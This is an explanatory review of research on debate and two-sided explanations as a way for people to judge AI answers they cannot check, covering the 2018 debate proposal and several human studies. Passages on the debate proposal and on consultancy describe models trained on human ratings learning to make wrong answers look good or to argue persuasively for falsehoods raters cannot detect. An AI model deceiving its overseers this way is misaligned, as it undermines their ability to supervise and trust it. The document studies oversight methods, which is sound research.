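# Showing people arguments for both the correct and the incorrect answer

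## One explanation or two opposed ones: the idea and how it is tested

When an AI system answers a question that a person cannot easily check, it usually gives reasons only for that answer. A different design has the system argue for two competing answers and lets the person choose. Depending on the field, researchers call this contrastive explanation, single-turn debate or, if the two sides can reply to each other, just debate. They hope it will stop people from trusting fluent explanations of wrong answers and let people supervise systems with more knowledge than they have. Researchers have tested it on people since 2022, with conflicting results.

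Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, illustrate both formats with the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. When asked to judge the claim and explain why, ChatGPT answered that it was true because Voyager 2, which flew past in August 1989, is the only spacecraft to have visited, and Neptune has 14 known moons. This is a single-answer explanation because it supports only the answer the system chose. The researchers then prompted the same model to explain why the claim is true and, separately, why it is false. For "true", it repeated the points about Voyager 2 and the 14 moons. For "false", it cited proposals for future missions, concluded that more than one spacecraft had already visited, and said that having 14 moons contradicted "more than 13". Shown side by side, with no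 sign of which is sound, the two texts form an argument pair, which is two arguments on one question, one for the correct answer and one for an incorrect answer.

The judge is the person who reads the arguments and picks an answer. With a single explanation, the judge accepts or rejects its verdict, and has to find any reasons to reject it without help. With a pair, the judge compares arguments for two opposing answers. This is easy for Neptune, since a planned mission is not a visit and 14 is more than 13, but it gets harder when the argument for the false answer is well made. However, with a pair the judge no longer learns which answer the system itself would have given, which is useful to know if the system is usually right.

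### Why a single explanation worries researchers

An explanation makes people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions along with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Without an explanation, people agreed with Theta's correct answers 67.2% of the time and with its incorrect answers 78.2% of the time. With an explanation, those figures rose to 78.2% and 82.8%. Agreement with the incorrect answers was high because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Explanations also made people more confident in both cases and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

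Over-reliance means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations increased over-reliance, lowering people's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the system was wrong, but they raised accuracy by 11 points when it was right. If both effects stayed the same size elsewhere, adding an explanation would raise average accuracy for any model that is right more than about 30% of the time. The case against single explanations therefore rests on their effect when the system is wrong, which matters most where a single error has serious consequences. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people agreed with those 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. This hints that an opposing argument might help by supplying a contradiction when the explanation contains none.

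Wrong advice can also change whether people answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong. In three of the experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer, without and with AI advice.

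| Experiment | People | How the advice arrived | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | Recorded, on request | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | Recorded, on request | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | 843 | Recorded, on request, with payment reminders | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Recorded, shown automatically | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

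With no money at stake, people with AI advice gave correct answers 9.2% of the time, against 27.5% for people without it. They answered more questions and still got fewer right, so some must have given up answers that they would have got right alone. Their average confidence, which only the second experiment measured, was 75.9 on a 100-point scale, against 29.6 for people without advice. Money helped a little, leading people to request advice less often and, in the fourth experiment, raising the accuracy of those who saw advice from 7% to 14%. The researchers had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined to answer, but none of the three experiments supported this.

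These effects are very large, partly because Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions and the model so that the advice would be wrong. When asked what car one character drives, Step 3.5 Flash answered that it was a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected her "practical and resourceful nature"; she drives a Toyota Aygo. Stronger models also got that question wrong but often got the others right. The experiments therefore show the harm that wrong advice does, but they don't estimate the average effect of advice. The researchers say that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. The experiments compared advice with no advice and didn't vary the explanation.

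People who receive a mix of good and bad advice can also rely on it too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an aircraft-identification task in which both West Point cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they switched to an incorrect recommendation. The public made such switches in 9% of trials. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people used advice from seven artificial advisers of differing quality less than they could have. A format that only made people more suspicious would reduce over-reliance but worsen under-reliance, so a pair of arguments is useful only if it helps people tell good answers from bad ones.

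### The debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, gives a reason to expect that showing people opposed arguments might help them judge answers. The paper addresses a problem in training. If people reward an AI system for answers that look good to them, and they cannot tell good answers from bad ones, the system learns to make its answers look good. The paper proposes a game instead, in which two systems see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

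"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to list all the considerations beforehand, and couldn't have. Each side raises the objection that most weakens the other's case, and the debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

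All of this depends on the paper's central claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar will lose to a capable opponent, and systems trained to win will learn to tell the truth persuasively.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm *H* that outputs true or false. Working alone on a question *q*, it can settle only questions that are easy to compute. If someone hands it a piece of evidence *x* to check, it can settle any question for which some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true, a class called NP, thought to be much larger. Now let an opponent respond with *y*. The first speaker wins if

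∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

that is, if there is an opening argument *x* such that *H* still outputs "true" whatever reply *y* the opponent finds. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". When the number of turns may grow with the size of the question (polynomially, in the technical phrase), the game with perfect play can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. In principle, then, a weak judge can supervise very strong debaters.

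"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and one of them had to argue for the wrong label. They took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. With randomly chosen pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four. When the two programs chose the pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. In those debates, the lying program had to name its false label in advance. Without that requirement, the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

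The judge there was a neural network, and the debaters could not lie about the pixels. With human judges, the central claim becomes an assumption about psychology, which no theorem can settle. Irving and colleagues themselves raise the problem of belief bias, which is that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the judge may never listen to Bob. The follow-up essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust might reach better answers than they could alone, while a judge who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed would reward the debater who confirms it. The essay's guess is that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it. Experiments are needed to find out which side of the threshold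 most people are on.

An argument pair with no replies tests only part of this. In the formula above, *y* comes after *x* and can target its weakest point. When two writers work separately, neither knows what the other will say, so a false argument faces a general case for the other answer but no direct refutation. In the holiday example, the judge would read a case for Alaska and a case for Bali, and might never learn about the passport. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that argument pairs brought no gain in accuracy. They suggest one possible reason is that the strength of debate may lie in counter-arguments, replies that point out the flaws in a specific opposing argument. A failed experiment with pairs is therefore weak evidence against debate, though it does count against the simpler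 hope that seeing both sides is enough.

### What an experiment needs

To find out whether judges reach the correct answer, the experimenter has to know it already and the judge must not. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists further conditions, including that the false answer should be plausible, the debaters should know more than the judge, and the judge should be able to check at least some facts. If the debate is about a coin toss that only the debaters saw, the judge has no way to tell who is right.

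A debater is a person or model assigned to argue for one of the two answers. In the 2018 proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may agree, but most experiments force one of them to defend the false answer, since two honest people would otherwise both tell the truth. Experimenters usually simulate a system that is smarter than its supervisor by creating an information gap, a difference in what the debaters and the judge can see. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the debaters read a whole short story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotes, which the software had confirmed were word for word. In one round, the two sides could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. Parrish and colleagues instead let their judges open the full text, but for only 90 seconds.

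The result depends heavily on what the pair of arguments is compared with. The easiest baseline to beat is no help, where the judge sees only the question. A harder one gives the judge the quotations or retrieved passages without any argument. This comparison matters because a pair usually includes evidence, so if judges do better with a pair than with no help, the quotations may account for all of the improvement. A third baseline, the single-answer explanation, is closest to ordinary use, where a system gives its best answer and defends it.

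The last of the usual baselines is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer chosen by coin toss and so is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. A model trained that way may come to argue for falsehoods that its raters can't detect, and the consultant does so on purpose. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's word limit so that judges would get as much text per round as from two debaters. Researchers disagree about whether an adviser who is wrong half the time makes a fair baseline.

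An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. Groups of judges then answer the same questions, each group with a different kind of help. Each cell gives the number of questions the judges get right.

| What the judges see | All 100 questions | The 80 the model gets right | The 20 it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 55 | 46 | 9 |
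| Evidence only | 75 | 62 | 13 |
| Single-answer explanation | 78 | 72 | 6 |
| Argument pair | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| Consultancy | 62 | – | – |

The consultancy row has no split because a coin flip, not the model, picks the consultant's answer. Three research teams could correctly report different results from the same data. One could report that the pair raised accuracy by 15 points over no help, or by 8 over consultancy. Another could report that it lowered accuracy by 5 points compared with the bare evidence and by 8 compared with an ordinary explanation. A third could look only at the model's mistakes and report that the pair doubled the number of correct judgments, from 6 to 12.

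Which format does better also depends on how accurate the model is. If the model gets only 50 of the 100 questions right, and judges perform as before on each type of question, the single explanation yields 60 correct judgments and the pair yields about 66. In this example, the two formats do equally well when the model is right about 63% of the time.

Studies should therefore report both overall accuracy (the share of questions on which the judge ends up right) and accuracy split by whether the model was right. Over-reliance lowers the judge's accuracy when the model is wrong, and needless distrust lowers it when the model is right.

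Calibration is a separate matter. It measures how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right, so that of all the answers given at 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Michael and colleagues built it into the score by which they ranked their judges:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Bluffing costs points. Take a judge who is right on 60% of questions of a certain kind. Claiming 60% confidence each time earns an average of about −0.97 before the charge for rounds, and claiming 90% earns about −1.42. The second term puts a price on time, which other experimenters cap, as Parrish and colleagues did, or simply record, as Si and colleagues did. Two arguments take longer to read than one, and a judge with unlimited time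 could often just read the source.

Experiments on argument pairs seldom measure how often judges abstain, which fell sharply in the film experiments. Parrish and colleagues asked judges to pick one of two answers, and Si and colleagues asked for "true" or "false" with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Michael and colleagues' judges could give both answers a 50% chance. When forced to choose, a judge who is still undecided after reading both arguments must guess, and will be wrong about half the time. If judges could decline to answer, some of those errors would become "I don't know", which may be a better result in medicine or law.

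## Written arguments for both answers to reading questions

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues, most of them at New York University, ran about as direct a test of this design as anyone has. They paid one group of people to write arguments for the correct and incorrect answers to questions about short stories, and paid another group to choose between the answers. The pairs of arguments did not help the second group choose. Later that year, the team ran a similar test with counter-arguments added and again found no gain.

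### The questions

Arguments don't help a judge who can find the answer in a few seconds, so the questions had to be hard to answer by skimming. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 such questions for *QuALITY*. Hired writers read a text in full and then wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Most of the texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Many of the questions require interpretation, such as judging how a character feels about the rest of a crew, and few can be answered with a name or a place.

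Two groups of readers then tried the questions. Hurried readers had 40 seconds with the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. Careful readers read the whole text with no time limit. Pang and colleagues dropped any question that most careful readers found ambiguous. They called a question hard if most hurried readers got it wrong, as they did on half of the final set. Three new readers then answered a sample of the questions without a time limit. Their majority choice matched the official answer on 93.5% of the sample and on 89.1% of the hard questions in it. So there is usually a right answer, and a person who spends most of an hour on the story will usually find it.

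For each argument pair, Parrish and colleagues wanted one tempting answer from the three wrong ones. They chose one that at least three of five hurried readers had picked, or that more than half of the careful readers had named as the best of the wrong answers. In about half of the cases, the same answer met both criteria. They discarded questions where no wrong answer met either.

Hurried and careful readers can be tempted by different wrong answers. Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, has a copy of QuALITY with each reader's vote. One question asks why a space official called Gubelin resents a pilot's decision to retire. All three careful readers chose the correct answer, that he fears it will end space exploration. Three of the five hurried readers chose the answer that he hates the welfare state for taking away people's drive, a complaint he makes loudly in the story. Two of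 the careful readers thought the most tempting wrong answer was that he wanted to avoid the trouble of training a replacement.

### Ninety seconds to judge

Parrish and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers out of 112 applicants. A writer read a story and argued for one of the two answers to each question in at most 500 characters, adding one to three supporting snippets, which were passages of up to 250 characters copied from the story. Nobody told the writers which answers were correct, though they could usually have worked it out from the story. They earned $18 per story, plus 10 cents each time a judge chose a correct answer they had argued for and 50 cents each time a judge chose an incorrect one, because incorrect answers are harder to defend. The final dataset holds 2,944 arguments on 112 texts, half of them for correct answers.

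The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had scored above 90% on a short reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer. They then saw the full story, either alone, with snippets for both answers, or with both the snippets and the arguments, depending on the condition. Clicking a snippet scrolled the story to the place it came from. When the time ran out, everything disappeared and the judges had 30 more seconds to choose. They rotated through the three conditions but never saw the same question in more than one. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

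The table gives the judges' accuracy, split by which readers the wrong answer had tempted.

| Wrong answer had tempted | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5. Judges with arguments were still 1 to 5 points more accurate than judges with only the story, so without the snippet condition, argument pairs would have seemed to help slightly. Parrish and colleagues treat the drop only as a sign that the arguments had no clear effect, not as evidence of harm.

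The median judge took 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with snippets, and 57 with snippets and arguments. Three extra seconds is too little time to read two arguments, so judges who read them must have spent less time on the snippets or the story. Some judges skipped the arguments. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they used the arguments. Another 21 said they had ignored them from the start, or had given up on them partway through after finding them too misleading. The researchers could not classify the other 19. Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't. Neither reading the arguments nor mistrusting them made a significant difference to accuracy.

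The arguments did affect which answers judges chose. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to pick its answer, and for every extra snippet, about 4.2 points. But arguments for false answers were just as long as arguments for true ones, so preferring longer arguments could not help judges find the correct answer. The researchers also looked for words that distinguished correct or persuasive arguments but found no clear pattern.

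Parrish and colleagues describe their study as limited in scope and say it is not strong evidence against the format in general. The mistrust in the survey made them wonder whether it is a mistake to give people misleading arguments on purpose. But they argue that language models mislead people anyway, and that this could do more harm when nobody says that an explanation might be wrong.

### A false argument built from real quotations

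One of the published argument pairs is about Si Pond, the pilot whose retirement upset Gubelin in Reynolds's *Spaceman on a Spree* (1963). Si, the last trained space pilot, retires at thirty, and his department gives him a banquet. He then goes to Manhattan to celebrate, and a woman recognises him in the Kudos Room, a bar known for celebrities. The question is what showed that Si was humble. The correct answer is that he didn't realise he would count as a celebrity at the Kudos Room. The incorrect answer is his "quaint behavior" at the banquet.

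The writer who had to defend the banquet argued that Si's colleagues valued prestige and a high standard of living, while Si cared about neither and wanted only enough money for necessities. All three supporting snippets are genuine. In one, Si would have liked "something a bit more tangible" than a watch, which the writer took to mean something practical. The snippet leaves out the rest of Reynolds's sentence, "such as a few shares of Variable Basic to add to his portfolio".

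In the other two snippets, Si does not share his colleagues' standards and thinks it better to retire on a small income than to make more trips. In the story, this is because he is terrified of a madness that afflicts pilots on long flights. The argument leaves out that Si was "grinning inwardly" at the banquet because the department no longer had any hold over him. The thing Reynolds calls quaint is the watch. Before going out in Manhattan, Si carefully attaches his space pin to his lapel, since a bit of prestige can't hurt. All three snippets would have passed as verified quotes.

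The argument for the correct answer is not much better. It cites Si's delight at being in the bar and claims that he shows humility by being struck by the woman's beauty. Neither writer used what is probably the best evidence of humility in the story. When the woman praises his six trips to the planets, Si answers "modestly" that two of them were only to the Moon. A judge who relied on the arguments had to choose between two strained readings, although clicking on the snippet about the watch would have shown the rest of the sentence it came from.

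### Counter-arguments and the option to abstain

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether replies would help judges. They took stories and arguments from the earlier dataset and hired new writers, who read both arguments in a pair and wrote a counter-argument to one. When a judge sided with a writer, the bonus was now 20 cents for defending a correct answer and 75 cents for defending an incorrect one.

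The researchers checked the writers' work by reading everything written about four randomly chosen stories. About 90% of the counter-arguments for the correct answer and 85% of those for the incorrect answer clearly responded to the opposing argument. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the rater could not think of a better argument, the counter-arguments averaged 7.9 for the correct answer and 7.1 for the incorrect answer. The original arguments had averaged 7.5 and 7.2, respectively.

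A counter-argument does not always add much. Smith (1956), in *The Snare*, describes four people who climb into an alien ship on the Moon and find that it is carrying them away. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the incorrect one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer for the incorrect answer reasons that masters who want their captives alive are probably bounty hunters. The writer for the correct answer has already noted in the opening argument that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and the counter-argument repeats this and adds that the masters want to study the passengers. In the other counter-argument, the writer for the incorrect answer accuses the opponent of hiding the masters' ill intent and quotes a passenger who says they were caught "like rabbits in a snare". The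 quotation is real here too, but the ship tells the passengers that its masters feel "only compassion and curiosity".

The researchers hired 32 freelancers as judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. They limited each judgment to five minutes, based on how long good judges had taken in the pilot. Each judge answered after seeing the story, the snippets and, in one condition, the opening arguments. They answered again after seeing the extra snippets and, in the same condition, the counter-arguments. Judges used a seven-point slider, with three levels of confidence on each side and "abstain" in the middle.

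Under the original payment scheme, abstaining earned 15 cents. A slight lean earned 30 cents if it was towards the correct answer and lost 5 cents if it was not. A judge who has probability *p* of being right should therefore lean when

30*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 15,

which is true when *p* is above about 57%. The researchers, working in steps of five points, described the threshold as 60%. Full confidence, worth 60 cents or minus 60, paid best from about 70%.

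Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. In a survey, several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive, or because they thought the point was to pick an answer. So the researchers changed the payments. Abstaining now earned 20 cents, and a slight lean earned 35 cents if right or lost 17 if wrong, which moved the break-even point to about 71% confidence. The researchers told judges to abstain if they were less than 75% confident. They also told them that an error was far worse than an abstention, and that nobody would lose the job for abstaining often.

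The table gives the results in per cent. The last column leaves out the abstentions.

| Payment | Judgment | Arguments shown | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Opening | No | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 81.4 |
| Original | Opening | Yes | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 | 78.1 |
| Original | After replies | No | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81.0 |
| Original | After replies | Yes | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 77.7 |
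| Favours abstaining | Opening | No | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 82.2 |
| Favours abstaining | Opening | Yes | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 82.0 |
| Favours abstaining | After replies | No | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83.0 |
| Favours abstaining | After replies | Yes | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 82.9 |

The share of correct answers ranges from 60.6% to 74.8%, mostly because judges declined to answer at different rates. If an abstention counts as an error, the payment scheme has a significant effect, because the new payments roughly tripled the number of abstentions. Without the abstentions, accuracy stays between about 78% and 83%. Under the new payments, judges with and without arguments were almost equally accurate. Under the original payments, judges with arguments were about 3 points less accurate, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few judges. Parrish and colleagues found no significant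 effect on accuracy from the arguments, the counter-arguments or the payment scheme, and no significant interaction between them.

The abstentions may be a more favourable sign. In the opening judgments without arguments, the new payments reduced correct answers by 11.5 points and errors by 3.4 points, so judges gave up more than three correct answers for every error they avoided. With arguments, they gave up fewer than two. Perhaps reading both sides helped people notice when they didn't know. But the new payments came in later rounds, after the judges had practised, and the difference could easily be noise.

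### Why the arguments did not help

A shortage of time is a weak explanation for why the arguments didn't help, even though the 90-second limit was tight. Two full-length arguments and the average number of snippets come to about 2,200 characters, or some 370 words, which takes most people around a minute and a half to read without looking at the story. Several people in the pilot complained that they had no time to read the arguments. But when Parrish and colleagues varied the limit in that pilot, accuracy hardly changed between 60 and 120 seconds, and any gain went mostly to people who saw only the story. In the later experiment, judges had five minutes, enough to read every word and then search the story, and the arguments still didn't help them.

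The lack of replies doesn't explain much either. After reading the counter-arguments, judges went from 72.8% correct to 72.2% under the original payments and from 60.6% to 64.7% under the new ones. Judges who saw no arguments improved by almost as much under the new payments, so the extra snippets or the second look probably account for the rise. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used AI models as debaters and judge, also found the judge equally accurate after one turn and after two. Still, one exchange of prepared replies is a limited form of debate, because the writers could not answer the counter-arguments and the judges could not ask about points they doubted.

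The snippets may explain more of this. Both writers supplied them, so judges in the snippet condition already saw the best passages each side could find, without the commentary. The snippets also showed judges where to look in the story, which would explain why people with snippets finished 15 seconds sooner. An argument can then add only an interpretation of those passages, and a dishonest writer can mislead judges most through the interpretation, as the example of Si Pond's watch shows.

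It is uncertain how much of an answer fits into a few snippets. According to *L-Eval* (2023), a test of language models on long texts, extracted paragraphs are enough to solve most QuALITY questions. Pang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They used the correct answer to find the 300 most relevant words of each text. Given only these words, the best language models they had got at most 78.3% of questions right, 15 points below people who had read the whole text. Models in 2021 were weak readers, so that figure probably understates what the excerpts contain. Either way, people with snippets were right only about 73% of the time when choosing between two answers, so a helpful argument could have raised their accuracy considerably.

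The experiments differ greatly in size. The 90-second experiment had three judges for each of about 1,470 questions, or about 4,400 judgments per condition. If those judgments were independent, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about one point. The same people judged many questions, so the judgments aren't quite independent, but a true gain of five points would still be very unlikely to appear as a loss. The experiment with counter-arguments is much weaker. Its statistical test has 12 degrees of freedom, so it rests on 13 judges and could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

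Some of the questions were also poorly suited to debate. The researchers read the arguments closely and found that in many cases one answer was plainly false, and the writer defending it had to lie or take facts out of context. Other questions were matters of interpretation, such as a story's mood. For these, both answers could be defended, one was only somewhat better, and the two arguments were about equally convincing. Careful readers may still agree on the best answer to such a question, but an opponent has no false claim to point out.

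The remaining possible explanation is that all the judges could open the story, so they never depended on the arguments. Even judges who had only the story were right about two thirds of the time. Later experiments on QuALITY that hid the story from the judges did find that debate helped, which makes this explanation more plausible, but they also changed who wrote the arguments and what the researchers compared them with, among other things. Hiding the story also puts judges at a disadvantage, because they can no longer click on a snippet to read the rest of the sentence.

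## Fact-checking with one explanation for "true" and one for "false"

In 2023, Si and colleagues compared argument pairs with single-answer explanations, which Parrish and colleagues had not done. The 2023 study used claims to fact-check instead of stories. Seeing both explanations, rather than one, made people more accurate when the model was wrong and less accurate when it was right.

### Five kinds of help

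The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia to fool other crowdworkers. The researchers drew 200 claims, half true and half false, all of which take at least two sentences of Wikipedia to check. They recruited 80 people online and put 16 in each of five groups. Participants each judged 20 claims with no time limit and were told not to search the web.

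One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs picked by a search program, averaging 188 words each. These paragraphs contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims. The other groups saw a single-answer explanation, an argument pair, or both the paragraphs and a single-answer explanation that cited them.

ChatGPT wrote all the explanations using GPT-3.5, a model that is now more than three years old. Its prompt always included the ten paragraphs. Its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims with those paragraphs and 59.5% without them.

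The table shows each group's accuracy separately for claims ChatGPT judged correctly and claims it judged incorrectly, even for people who never saw its verdict. A dash means the researchers gave no exact figure.

| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Single-answer explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
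| Argument pair | – | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and single-answer explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Compared with the single explanation, the pair raised accuracy by 21 percentage points where ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where ChatGPT was right. Both differences are statistically significant, although the first is based on only about 70 judgments in each group. The pair lowered accuracy overall because ChatGPT was usually right. Weighting the two columns by how often ChatGPT was right (78%) and wrong (22%) gives an overall accuracy of about 76% for the single explanation and 69% for the pair.

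Where ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw the pair of explanations were 56% accurate, which is not much better than chance. The pair therefore did little to help them find the truth and mostly stopped ChatGPT from misleading them. Showing only the claim would have done much of that, since people who saw only the claim were 49% accurate, 14 points above those who saw a single explanation. The pair adds an opposing argument but also hides the model's verdict, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

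The pair of explanations did not lead to significantly higher accuracy than the Wikipedia passages either. Similarly, in the reading experiments, arguments gave no benefit beyond the snippets they relied on. People who read the passages took two and a half times as long as those who read a single explanation, with almost the same overall accuracy.

### When each format does better

Let *p* be the share of claims that the model gets right. If people keep the accuracies in the table, the single explanation and the pair do equally well when

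0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) = 0.73*p* + 0.56(1 − *p*).

This simplifies to 0.14*p* = 0.21(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.6. Showing both explanations is better when the model is right less than 60% of the time, and showing a single explanation is better above that. GPT-3.5's accuracy was almost exactly 60% without Wikipedia and well above that with Wikipedia.

The same arithmetic works for the other formats. The next table gives the expected accuracy, in per cent, for models of different quality.

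| Model is right on | Single explanation | Argument pair | Passages | Passages and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of claims | 61.0 | 64.5 | 66.5 | 65.0 |
| 60% of claims | 66.2 | 66.2 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| 78% of claims | 75.6 | 69.3 | 73.5 | 77.3 |
| 90% of claims | 81.8 | 71.3 | 76.5 | 82.6 |

Showing both explanations is not the best choice in any row. Passages alone do better whenever the model is right more than a quarter of the time, though the differences could be due to chance. Passages with an explanation look best for accurate models, but Si and colleagues found that this combination was not significantly better than passages or explanations alone, and it took the longest.

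The break-even point of 60% is only an illustration. It is very imprecise because each group had just 16 people. The variation between participants implies a 95% range of roughly 35% to 85%, which includes GPT-3.5's actual accuracy of 78%. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If accepting a wrong verdict from the model is twice as bad as rejecting a correct one, the break-even point rises to 75%. Someone might weigh errors this way because a popular model can lead many people into the same mistake.

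The biggest assumption is that the accuracies in the table stay fixed as the model improves. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice, and its users may trust it more. Both effects would lower the 35% and favour showing the pair. But a better model can also write a stronger argument for the false answer, which would make the pair less useful.

These accuracies also vary between tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw single explanations written by a language model answered 89.2% of questions correctly when the model was right and 47.5% when it was wrong. They scored 72.5% overall, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the predictions. Replacing Si and colleagues'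 87% and 35% with 89.2% and 47.5%, and leaving the pair's figures unchanged, would lower the break-even point from 60% to about 34%. The pair would no doubt also perform differently on LSAT questions, so 34% is no more reliable than 60%, but the drop shows how sensitive the break-even point is to these accuracies.

### A similar test with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with a current model. The closest study is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which used hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, produced the answers, and the related DeepSeek V3 wrote explanations of them. Both models are much newer than GPT-3.5 but well behind the best models of late 2026.

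The participants were high school graduates, who could follow the explanations but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four correct and four incorrect, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Rejected incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% |
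| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 53.1% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 46.0% |

The pattern is the same as in 2023. People's accuracy was about 6 points lower with the two-sided explanation than with a one-sided one when the model was right, and about 11 points higher when it was wrong. The two formats would lead to equal accuracy if the model were right 64% of the time, close to the earlier 60%. Some of that closeness must be luck, because each figure rests on only about 100 judgments and neither the 6-point nor the 11-point difference is large enough to rule out chance.

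The format differs slightly from that of Si and colleagues' experiment, though. People knew the model's answer and read arguments for and against it, so the opposing argument was the only thing that changed. The gain on incorrect answers was about half as large as in theirs. Hiding the model's answer may have produced part of the earlier gain, although the tasks are too different to be sure.

Palod and colleagues write that, compared with showing the answer alone, only the two-sided explanation helped people both accept more correct answers and reject more incorrect ones. In their figures, however, the summaries also did both, by smaller margins. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with either the two-sided explanation or the model's full reasoning, and 58.3% with the one-sided explanation.

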